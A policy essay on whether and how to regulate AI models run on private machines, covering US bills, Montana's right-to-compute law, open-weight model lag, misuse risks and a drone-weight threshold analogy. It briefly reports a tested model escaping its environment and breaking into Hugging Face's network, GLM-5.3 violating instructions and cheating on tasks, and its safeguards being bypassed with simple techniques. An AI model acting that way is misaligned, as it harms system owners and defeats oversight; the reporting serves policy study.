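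The revenue threshold makes sense as a way to spare small companies the cost of compliance. Suppose a data-centre chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost nearly $140 million. Few companies with modest revenue could pay for that, but a start-up with rich investors could. If it published the weights, people could download a model whose developer had only the lighter duties. The developer's revenue would have no effect on what someone could do with the downloaded file.

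None of these three laws requires a developer to get approval before publishing weights. California may add stronger powers. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November the state put forward proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. An emergency shutdown could stop a company's own service, but not copies that people had already downloaded.

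### Montana's right to compute

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) limits how state and local governments may restrict owning or using computational resources privately for lawful purposes. Restrictions that infringe rights to property and free expression must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This requirement resembles strict scrutiny, a test that American courts apply to laws burdening fundamental rights and that governments often fail.

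The Act defines computational resources broadly, to include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so it plausibly covers both a graphics card and a file of model weights. It restrains government use of permits and tests as well as outright bans. A Montana agency that wanted people to apply before running a large model would have to identify an interest "of the highest order" that it could not protect by less restrictive means.

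The Act gives four examples of interests that qualify:

- making critical infrastructure facilities that use AI control adopt a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or stopping nuisances caused by data centres

The list is not exhaustive, so the state could argue that preventing a serious cyberattack also qualifies. But none of the examples covers merely possessing a capable model. The Act also leaves intellectual property and federal law intact, so a Montanan must still follow a model's licence, and Congress could still require a federal permit.

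It contains one new duty. Anyone who uses an AI system to make or substantially influence consequential decisions in controlling critical infrastructure must develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. An earlier version's title referred instead to "shutdown capabilities", a much more demanding requirement.

Legislators in New Hampshire, Ohio and South Carolina have proposed their own right-to-compute measures. These laws protect users differently from an as-of-right allowance. Under the English 4-metre rule, owners know in advance what they can build, whereas Montana's test contains no figure and applies equally to a laptop and a warehouse full of chips. Users might therefore have to wait for a court to decide whether a restriction is valid. A later legislature could also repeal the Act or pass a specific exception to it. Montana's legislature linked the right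 to the state constitution, but the courts would ultimately decide whether the constitution protects it.

If Montana introduced a tiered scheme, the highest tier would probably be the easiest to defend, because the state could cite the possibility of mass harm. A requirement to register moderately capable models might be harder to defend, because the state would need to explain why punishing misuse afterwards, which is less restrictive, would not be enough.

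### Bills before Congress

The main proposals in Congress concern developers and the release of advanced models. They would affect home users mostly by changing which models they can download.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). FPF notes that a company needed more than $50 million in gross revenue to count as a frontier developer, and Roll Call reports that the duties on large developers began at $500 million in revenue. Unlike California's law, the draft would therefore have left out a company with little revenue that trained and published a very powerful model.

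The part on frontier models became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It was introduced on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Act set tiers for companies rather than for the models people might run. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that its requirements, which included risk management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, varied with the size of the developer.

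The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released a discussion draft on 2 December (Targeted News Service), and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

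| Bill | Who tests the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models |

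MONITOR comes closest to the kind of licensing system that would make a permission-free allowance meaningful. Developers would need approval to release a model above a threshold, while models below it could be published and run freely. Once a model was approved, anyone could run it, much as a planning authority might approve a type of prefabricated extension at the factory and let any homeowner put one up.

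Critics of SAFE say it would end the release of open weights. Hashim and colleagues do not discuss open weights in their comparison, but two of the features they describe could plausibly discourage their release. The first is the power to block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous. A company that hosts its own model can add safeguards or withdraw the model later, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards and keep the file. A careful evaluator would therefore have to judge an open-weight model without its safeguards, and more models would fail.

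The second is liability. SAFE would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A developer can monitor its own service, but not what thousands of downloaded copies are doing. If the liability extended to those copies, publishing a frontier model's weights could become too risky for many companies. The critics are probably right to expect fewer open releases at the frontier, but their argument is much weaker for small models.

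The sponsors do not answer this objection in their published comments. In Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), she describes the emergency power as "targeted" at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and Don Beyer invites more feedback. None of the three sponsors mentions open weights there.

SAFE's delayed start would also limit its effect. Most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If the 93-day lag that Raschka estimated for Kimi K3.1 Pro held, people could download models as capable as today's best more than a year before most of the Act applied.

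A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make developers of the most powerful systems maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). A developer can do this on its own servers but not to copies that other people have downloaded. If the duty covered every copy, a developer could not comply and also publish the weights in the ordinary way, but open release could continue if the duty covered only the copies that the developer runs. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, report that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee on energy and commerce, favours a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

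Campaigners have also proposed keeping publication legal but making developers liable for resulting harm. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026), a developer that releases weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later use or modified version, so victims would not have to prove negligence. The liability would last for five years after release, although people could keep the downloaded files for much longer.

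Compute thresholds are disputed in Congress too. In October, David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser on AI, attacked a draft bill by Anthropic that treated models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems. He warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The threshold is a tenth of California's, and falling training costs would bring more companies over it each year, but it would still be far beyond the reach of anyone training at home.

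The most restrictive proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Even the best current models fall short of most definitions of superintelligence, but Reason reported that the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. This makes the criticism more plausible, because a model could have one of those traits without being superintelligent. Whether the ban threatened home users would depend on how widely the traits applied and whether the offence covered possession or only development.

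### Federal review and Chinese models

The administration already reviews new frontier models without a statute, under a voluntary system that President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026. Officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces their change of attitude to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability.

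In practice, developers may have less choice about the reviews than the word "voluntary" implies. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR, which requires approval before release, would in effect formalise what the administration is doing now. A company that depends on federal contracts and goodwill has good reason to wait for a favourable review, even if no law requires it. The reviews also offer less certainty than a statute, because developers have no fixed threshold to plan around and no clear right of appeal.

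The White House has since added a body called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. At its first meeting, it commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and assigned an official to set up incident reporting (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These measures all concern developers, but many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and a foreign company that publishes weights has much less reason to cooperate.

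In July, the administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models. Nvidia, which sells the chips that many of these models run on, organised an open letter against this. Masnick (2026), a technology writer who strongly opposes such limits, recounts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories. OpenAI and Google signed within days. Anthropic did not, though it said it opposed a ban. Both the signatories and the companies that sell access to closed models had commercial reasons for their positions.

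On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, they named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs called this use a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

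Those recommendations would not restrict private use. A novelist could keep running Kimi at home, but a freelance programmer working on a federal contract might have to use a different model for that job. Such a ban is easier to enforce than a ban on home use, because a federal agency can write it into a contract and ask the contractor what software it uses. Even so, the chairs warned that companies would need years to remove Chinese models they had already adopted.

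## What can a model on a private machine do, and who else does it affect?

The Chinese models that worried the two House chairs mostly run on servers. A home computer can run only much smaller models, so the case for limiting private use depends on how much weaker those models are and what harm they can still do.

### How far home models trail the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on one top gaming graphics card performed about as well as the best models anywhere had 6 to 12 months earlier. This delay is called the *frontier lag*. To estimate it, Epoch AI collected test scores for the strongest open-weight models that would fit on each generation of card, fitted one trend line to those scores and another to the scores of frontier models, and averaged the distance between the two lines.

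| Benchmark | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Hard multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mixture of tests, including the two above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two models' answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

The lag was much longer when people judged the answers. That fits Epoch AI's warning that developers are more likely to tune small open models to benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer than on those tests. Small models were still catching up on LM Arena, gaining about 125 points a year compared with 80 for frontier models. Epoch AI also left out models too large to fit entirely in graphics memory. Some of these still run, though slowly, and counting them would shorten the lag a little.

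That estimate is 16 months old, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, contains no update for home hardware. The newer figures cover open-weight models of any size. In May 2026 Epoch AI put their average lag since January at four months, up from three months in its October 2025 analysis. It measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Requiring the open model to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with increased the lag to six months.

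Raschka's December figure for the lag is shorter still, at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights, and it has grown because no better open-weight model has appeared since. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

All these figures probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Epoch AI acknowledges the same weakness and adds that the leading closed labs do not always release their best models.

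The models that set these records do not fit on a gaming card. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that GLM-5.2, by the Chinese developer Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, its weights need about 372 GB. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 Flash, a lighter model from the same company, has 320 billion. Even that model needs 160 GB, five times the memory of an RTX 5090. A personal blog post, *a year to fix security*, puts the hardware for running a "flash" model of this family at roughly $5,000 to $15,000. A keen hobbyist or a small firm could afford that, but it is much more than an ordinary home computer costs.

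Epoch AI's two 2025 estimates allow a rough guess at how far models on home machines now trail the best models. Models that ran on a single graphics card trailed by 6 to 12 months, while open-weight models of any size trailed by about three, so the one-card limit added three to nine months. If it still adds that much to the open-weight lag, home models now trail by about 7 to 13 months and perform about as well as the best models did between November 2025 and May 2026. The two estimates used different benchmarks, so the true lag could easily fall outside this range.

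### Sorting the effects on other people

The effects of a small house extension are modest, visible and usually reversible. The same three tests separate the possible effects of local AI.

| Effect | Possible size | Who would notice | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and power use | Small | The neighbours | Yes, by switching the machine off |
| Fraud and impersonation | From one person's savings to a company's millions | The victim, often too late | Sometimes, if a bank recovers the money |
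| Sexual images of real people and children | Severe for each victim, and one user can make thousands | Often nobody, until the images spread | Rarely, once someone has shared them |
| Cyberattack | From one email account to a hospital | The victim, sometimes months later | Damaged systems usually, stolen data never |
| Biological misuse | Potentially many deaths | Perhaps nobody, until people fall ill | No |
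| Agents acting on outside systems | As large as the agent's access allows | The owner of the other system | Some actions, such as a mistaken order |

Noise and power use are the effects most like those of a house extension. An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, less than a third of what a typical fan heater uses. A server with eight B300 chips, the kind Vast.ai recommends for Kimi K3, draws about 14 kilowatts. That would take up the whole supply of a British house with a 60-amp main fuse, and the neighbours might well hear the fans. Ordinary nuisance law can deal with the noise, which has little to do with AI, since a gaming card is just as loud when running a game.

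The other effects are harder to regulate in this way, because the people affected don't know when to object. A neighbour can object to a wall before the builder starts, but someone who is later defrauded with a model doesn't know when a stranger downloads it.

### Fraud and sexual images

Criminals already use AI for fraud. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of the company's finance chief and other colleagues. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026), a security practitioner's newsletter, describes more routine uses, such as improving phishing messages and cloning websites.

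Email fraud doesn't require a particularly capable model. A small one can write a convincing fake email from a bank, and people have run models good enough for that at home for years. A capability threshold low enough to stop fraudsters would therefore also apply to nearly everyone who uses a local model to write letters.

The strongest evidence that local models in particular cause harm concerns sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images online and gets them removed, examined one dark-web forum in 2023 and counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted in a month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law. The charity warned that offenders could download everything they needed and then make images offline, where nobody could detect them. It also found 3,440 AI-generated abuse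 videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

Image generators can be tiny by the standards of language models. The original Stable Diffusion, released in 2022 and the basis for many modified versions, has only about a billion parameters and runs on an ordinary gaming card. A scheme that sets tiers by general capability would put it at or near the bottom, with no duties. The UK's proposed offence of possessing a tool made to generate child sexual abuse images suits the problem better, because it does not depend on how powerful the tool is.

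Hosted services can produce such material too. In January 2026, users of the social network X were getting its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women so that the women appeared undressed. After an outcry and pressure from regulators, the company restricted the feature. No company can impose such a restriction on a model stored on someone's own disk.

### Cyberattacks

The best-documented AI cyberattacks did not come from home computers. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by Booz Allen, an American consultancy that sells cyber defence, lists a 2025 espionage campaign that AI conducted almost entirely by itself. The attackers used Anthropic's hosted model. The report also mentions suspected Chinese actors who reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. State-backed groups can afford servers, so neither case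 is much evidence of what an individual could do with a gaming graphics card.

By September, Sanabria had seen little evidence that AI-made *zero-days*, attacks on flaws the software's maker does not yet know about, were becoming the norm among ordinary criminals. He says this is because criminals do no more work than they have to, and they can still make money from flaws that are years old. He expects them to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job.

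Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, went further that autumn, arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Mythos had leaked. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos in April, and by August Z.ai had an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, that Lambert thought had reached the same level. More than a month after its weights came out, he saw little public evidence that much had changed.

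"Black October" followed, a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" is the right word for the expensive work ahead. His partial retreat seems about right. A disclosure means that someone found and reported a flaw, often so the maker could fix it. A surge in disclosures therefore shows that finding flaws has become easier, but it is much weaker evidence about how many people have been attacked or whether the attackers used open-weight models.

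In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert. With five attempts at each task, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

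The longer figure comes from simulated networks, where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack. One network has about 20 machines, and attacking it takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than tasks, and the networks had no defenders.

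Other testers have reached broadly similar results. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 well below the newest closed models.

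In the government tests, GLM-5.2 did only as well as earlier and weaker models. SecureWorld repeated a more alarming claim, that GLM-5.2 had roughly matched Mythos, but that claim was based on targeted tests of spotting flaws in code. Spotting a flaw is only one part of an attack, and the government tests covered more of the process.

As the frontier advances, downloadable models can become more dangerous even if they stay equally far behind it. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that this gap has broadly held since July, but that the models anyone can download have become better at hacking. K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, although neither completed the hardest one.

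Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3 on real software. The developers of the Firefox browser publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases and built working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Lambert explains that one of these attacks could have stolen files from a person's computer if they just visited a hostile website. An attacker would still have to set up the site and get people to visit it, but Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so even a small share of them would be a lot of victims.

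None of these results comes from a model that fits on one gaming card. That is reassuring about home computers, but a criminal who can spend $1,000 on an attack can rent a server to run a larger model. An allowance based only on the hardware in someone's house would not account for rented servers.

Users can remove the safeguards in downloadable models, and some safeguards are weak to begin with. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) still got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai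 and so has an interest in the comparison. However, CAISI, which has no competing product, had already found that GLM-5.2 would help build cyberattacks despite its safeguards.

### Biology, and agents that act

Nobody has publicly documented a biological attack that depended on an AI model, so the evidence comes entirely from tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that frontier models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions, writing laboratory protocols and diagnosing failed experiments. Open-weight models will probably match them after the usual lag, with weaker controls. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models tested.

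Good answers from a model do not necessarily make someone competent in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant, and so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual steps. The participants used models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more.

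An *agent*, a model that can take actions such as running programs or sending messages, can hurt other people even when its user means no harm. Booz Allen recounts that in July 2026 a model undergoing tests found previously unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. That model belonged to a leading laboratory, but open-weight models show some of the same tendencies. The security firm Irregular found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could carry out multistage attacks and, in separate tests, that it violated its instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

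The danger from an agent depends on both how capable it is and what its user connects it to. A strong model can't break into anything if it only summarises documents on an offline laptop, but a weaker one with a company's passwords might do real damage.

### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

Because users can remove safeguards, some developers have tried to prevent a model from learning a dangerous ability by filtering the text they train it on. In the best-known experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained several language models from scratch and removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of some of them. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small enough for many home computers.

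The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the subject and did about as well as the others on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the safeguards developers usually add after training could withstand. Filtering increased the computation required by less than 1%. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so connecting it to a search tool would undo part of the benefit.

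Moonshot tried something similar with hacking, removing cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It said that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed 9.5 of the 57.5 points that the new model would otherwise have gained. K3.1 Pro is also the model that AISI found level with a leading closed model from June, so the filtering did not make it weak at hacking.

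The two results probably differ because of their subjects. Much of the dangerous knowledge about pathogens is specialised and appears in a limited number of documents, which a developer can find and remove. Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, so a developer cannot filter those out without ruining the model for its main use. A regulator could reasonably treat filtering as a good reason to worry less about a small model's knowledge of biology, but not about cyberattacks.

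### What local access adds

People who oppose limits on open models often reply that a criminal could do the same things without such a model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed this argument into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argue that researchers should measure *marginal risk*, the harm an open model adds to what people could already do with search engines, hosted models and other tools, after allowing for existing defences. They judged the research at the time insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

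RAND, an American research organisation, ran one of the few direct tests. In its 2024 study, teams planned a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts scored the plans and found no significant difference between the two groups in how workable they were. The later laboratory trial with beginners points the same way, so the argument has some experimental support.

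The argument is sound within limits, but it is easy to misuse. If everyone compares each new model with the last one released, no single release looks important. If each of ten releases made a certain attack 10% easier than the one before, the attack would become about 2.6 times as easy, yet a regulator who looked only at each increase would have approved every release. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any of these models existed, avoids the problem, though it gets harder to measure over time.

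An open model can add risk even when it is less capable than a hosted one, because the hosted model's provider can step in to stop misuse. AISI sees the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without the controls. Hospitals and small firms may struggle to use that time. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, who says that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

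For models that fit on a home computer, the marginal-risk argument is strongest in biology and hacking, where anyone with a bank card can use much more capable hosted and rented models. It is weakest for abuse images, because the offender benefits far more from being unmonitored than from using a more capable model.

Open models also benefit people who never run them. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated. The networking equipment maker Cisco has released open-weight models that look for flaws in code. AISI notes that some safety research requires access to the weights, and even Fasano and colleagues, who criticize GLM-5.3, accept that its abilities can help people secure their systems.

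These benefits depend on models of different sizes. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes how farmers in East Africa can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, from a model small enough to run on the phone. Almost any threshold would allow that model. The model that helped Hugging Face has 744 billion parameters and is among those a regulator would most want to control. A limit that kept such models from attackers would also deprive some defenders of a tool they have already used.

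## What should the tiers be measured in?

A regulator who wants to leave the cassava model alone but control the one that helped Hugging Face needs a quantity that separates them. Planning law uses metres for this. Ideally, a measure for AI would be cheap for officials to check, rise with the harm to other people, be hard to manipulate, and let users know their tier before they start.

Drone regulators once tried to calculate a threshold of this kind directly from the harm a drone could cause. Their answer, 250 grams, spread around the world, and its history shows how well a simple measure holds up.

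### From a falling drone to 250 grams

In October 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration set up a Registration Task Force of 25 organisations, including drone makers, pilots' associations and retailers. It gave them less than a month to recommend which drones people should have to register. According to the task force's *RTF ARC Recommendations Final Report* (2015), the members considered speed, payload, cameras and range, but chose weight because owners would find it easy to understand and would be more likely to comply.

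They began with a blow to the head. An object carrying 80 joules of energy, they reasoned, has a 30% chance of killing a person it hits there. They then looked for the weight of a drone that would land with that much energy. A falling object speeds up until the drag of the air balances its weight:

mass × 9.81 = ½ × air density × area × drag coefficient × speed²

By the task force's figures, a 250-gram drone stops accelerating at about 25 metres per second (57 miles per hour). Its kinetic energy at that speed is ½ × 0.25 × 25², or about 78 joules, which is close to the target.

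Next they estimated how often such a drone would kill someone on the ground:

deaths per flight hour = area × people per square metre × share of people exposed × chance of death ÷ hours between failures

= 0.02 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 100 = 4.7 × 10⁻⁸

That is less than one death in 20 million flight hours. The task force put the actual risk in general aviation, which includes private flying, about a thousand times higher, and judged the drone's risk reasonably acceptable.

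| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of death at 80 joules | 30% | A British defence ministry report on debris from explosions |
| Drag coefficient | 0.3 | Assumption |
| Area of the drone | 0.02 m² | Assumption (10 cm by 20 cm) |
| People on the ground | 0.0039 per m² | Assumption (a fairly dense city) |
| Share of people outdoors and exposed | 20% | Assumption |
| Time between failures | 100 hours | Assumption |

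The members acknowledged that this was rough. Some complained that they had too little time to check the assumptions. Some thought 250 grams was too strict, while others wanted no exemption at all. They left out collisions with aircraft because they had no data on them. They agreed that the figure was for registration only, and that the FAA should not use it to set operating rules unless safety concerns required it.

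Less than five months later, a second FAA committee used 250 grams as the limit for the lowest of its four risk categories, according to *Micro UAS Aviation Rulemaking Committee Report Released* (2016). Stockwell and Schulman complained in *Defining a Lowest-Risk UAS Category* (2016) that proposals in Europe, Canada and Russia had adopted the number too. Both worked for the drone maker DJI, which had sat on the task force and stood to gain from a higher limit.

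Stockwell and Schulman traced the 30% figure through a chain of citations to a 1968 study of casualties in a nuclear war. Its researchers extrapolated from tests with objects lighter than 10 grams. They also assumed that the war would destroy the health system, so that even superficial wounds would kill 10% of the time. The same curve implies that at least 80% of people hit by a police beanbag round would die. American records of injuries from beanbags and similar rounds show 8 deaths among 782 injuries, or about 1%.

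The drag coefficient of 0.3 was also doubtful, since that is about right for a sports car. Changing it to 1 raises the limit to 450 grams, and with further corrections Stockwell and Schulman reached about 2 kilograms. Their employer's interest is a good reason to be wary of the 2-kilogram figure, but the beanbag comparison is hard to dismiss.

They also found that plausible inputs to the calculation gave anything from 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻² deaths per flight hour, a range too wide to settle much. They concluded that pilot skill and the number of people below matter far more than the aircraft, which somewhat overstates the difference. In their own table, the drone's size and deadliness can change the risk by a factor of 10,000, and the number of people exposed by a factor of 100,000. Weight clearly matters, but a rule based on weight alone ignores a larger source of risk.

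### When light drones became capable

Manufacturers soon designed drones to fit the limit. The Mavic Mini of 2019 weighed "just 249 grams", according to DJI's *Take To The Skies With Mavic Mini*. Schulman, who had argued that the limit was far too low, now promoted its benefits. Airscope's *DJI Introduces 249-Gram Mavic Mini Drone* quotes him as writing that regulators had found drones under 250 grams "virtually harmless". DJI fitted a slightly smaller battery for Japan, where the limit was 200 grams. DroneXL (2020) reported that this lighter version sold very well. Japan has required registration for drones of 100 grams or more since June 2022, according to its transport ministry (MLIT, 2022).

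The UK made a similar change on 1 January 2026, when it lowered the weight at which anyone flying a drone outdoors must pass a free online theory test from 250 grams to 100 grams. *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules*, from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), estimated that this could affect up to 500,000 people. Under the CAA's *Drone and Model Aircraft Code*, owners of drones between 100 and 250 grams must also register if the drone has a camera.

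About 70% of those who gave a view had opposed extending the test to lighter drones. The CAA went ahead because, according to its *Review of UK Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Regulations* (2025), the old threshold may once have been appropriate, but many drones under 250 grams are now "highly capable" and can threaten safety and security. The regulator was worried about what a light drone could now do in the air, such as film people or enter restricted airspace. The danger from falling drones can't explain the new figure, because on the task force's formula a 100-gram drone lands with about 13 joules, a sixth of the energy the Americans had been willing to exempt.

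Drone manufacturers learned to fit much more capability into 249 grams, and AI developers are fitting more capability into a given number of parameters even faster.

The drone calculation would be hard to copy for AI. The task force multiplied averages, which is reasonable for a machine that fails at random, but a criminal with a capable model chooses the victim. There is also no good figure for how often people who download a given model try to attack someone with it. But the method's great merit is that the task force published each step, so its critics could find the weak ones. By contrast, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out in *Beyond FLOPs* that the EU and the United States chose different compute thresholds for AI without explaining the figures.

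### Five possible measures

The table shows how five candidates rate against the four tests. The ratings are judgements, since no study appears to have compared all five for local AI.

| Measure | Cheap to check? | Tracks harm? | Hard to manipulate? | Can the user know it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | From the developer's records, but not from the model file | Roughly, for large general models | Partly | Only if the developer publishes it |
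| Parameter count | Yes, from the file | Poorly | No | Yes |
| Hardware throughput | Yes, from the specifications | Poorly | No | Yes |
| Measured capability | No | Best of the five for misuse | Partly | Only if someone publishes the results |
| Features of use | Only when other people can see the use | Well, for effects on others | No | Yes |

Parameter count is the easiest measure to check, because anyone can read it from the file. But a fixed limit on size would repeat the problem with the 250-gram limit. Models that fit on one gaming card keep improving, so a limit of 40 billion parameters would allow more dangerous models every year. Size is also a poor guide to danger among small models. A generator with a billion parameters can produce abuse images, while a larger language model may be harmless.

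The law would also have to specify which parameters count. Many large models use a design called *mixture of experts*, which runs only some of the parameters for each token. One model might store a trillion parameters and use 32 billion for each token, while another stores 32 billion and uses all of them. Training them on the same text takes roughly the same compute, but the first needs about 30 times as much memory.

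Hardware throughput, the number of operations a machine performs each second, is usually listed in the manufacturer's specifications. It mainly affects how fast a model runs. A slower machine with enough memory gives the same answers but takes longer, and a user can combine several machines or rent a faster one. Throughput does limit how much a model can produce, but not enough to prevent fraud. A home computer generating 50 tokens a second could write more than 14,000 emails of 300 tokens in a day.

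Measured capability is closer to what the law is meant to regulate. A test can show whether a model finds software flaws or helps with dangerous biology, whatever its size. It can also distinguish two models of the same size when only one learned about pathogens in training.

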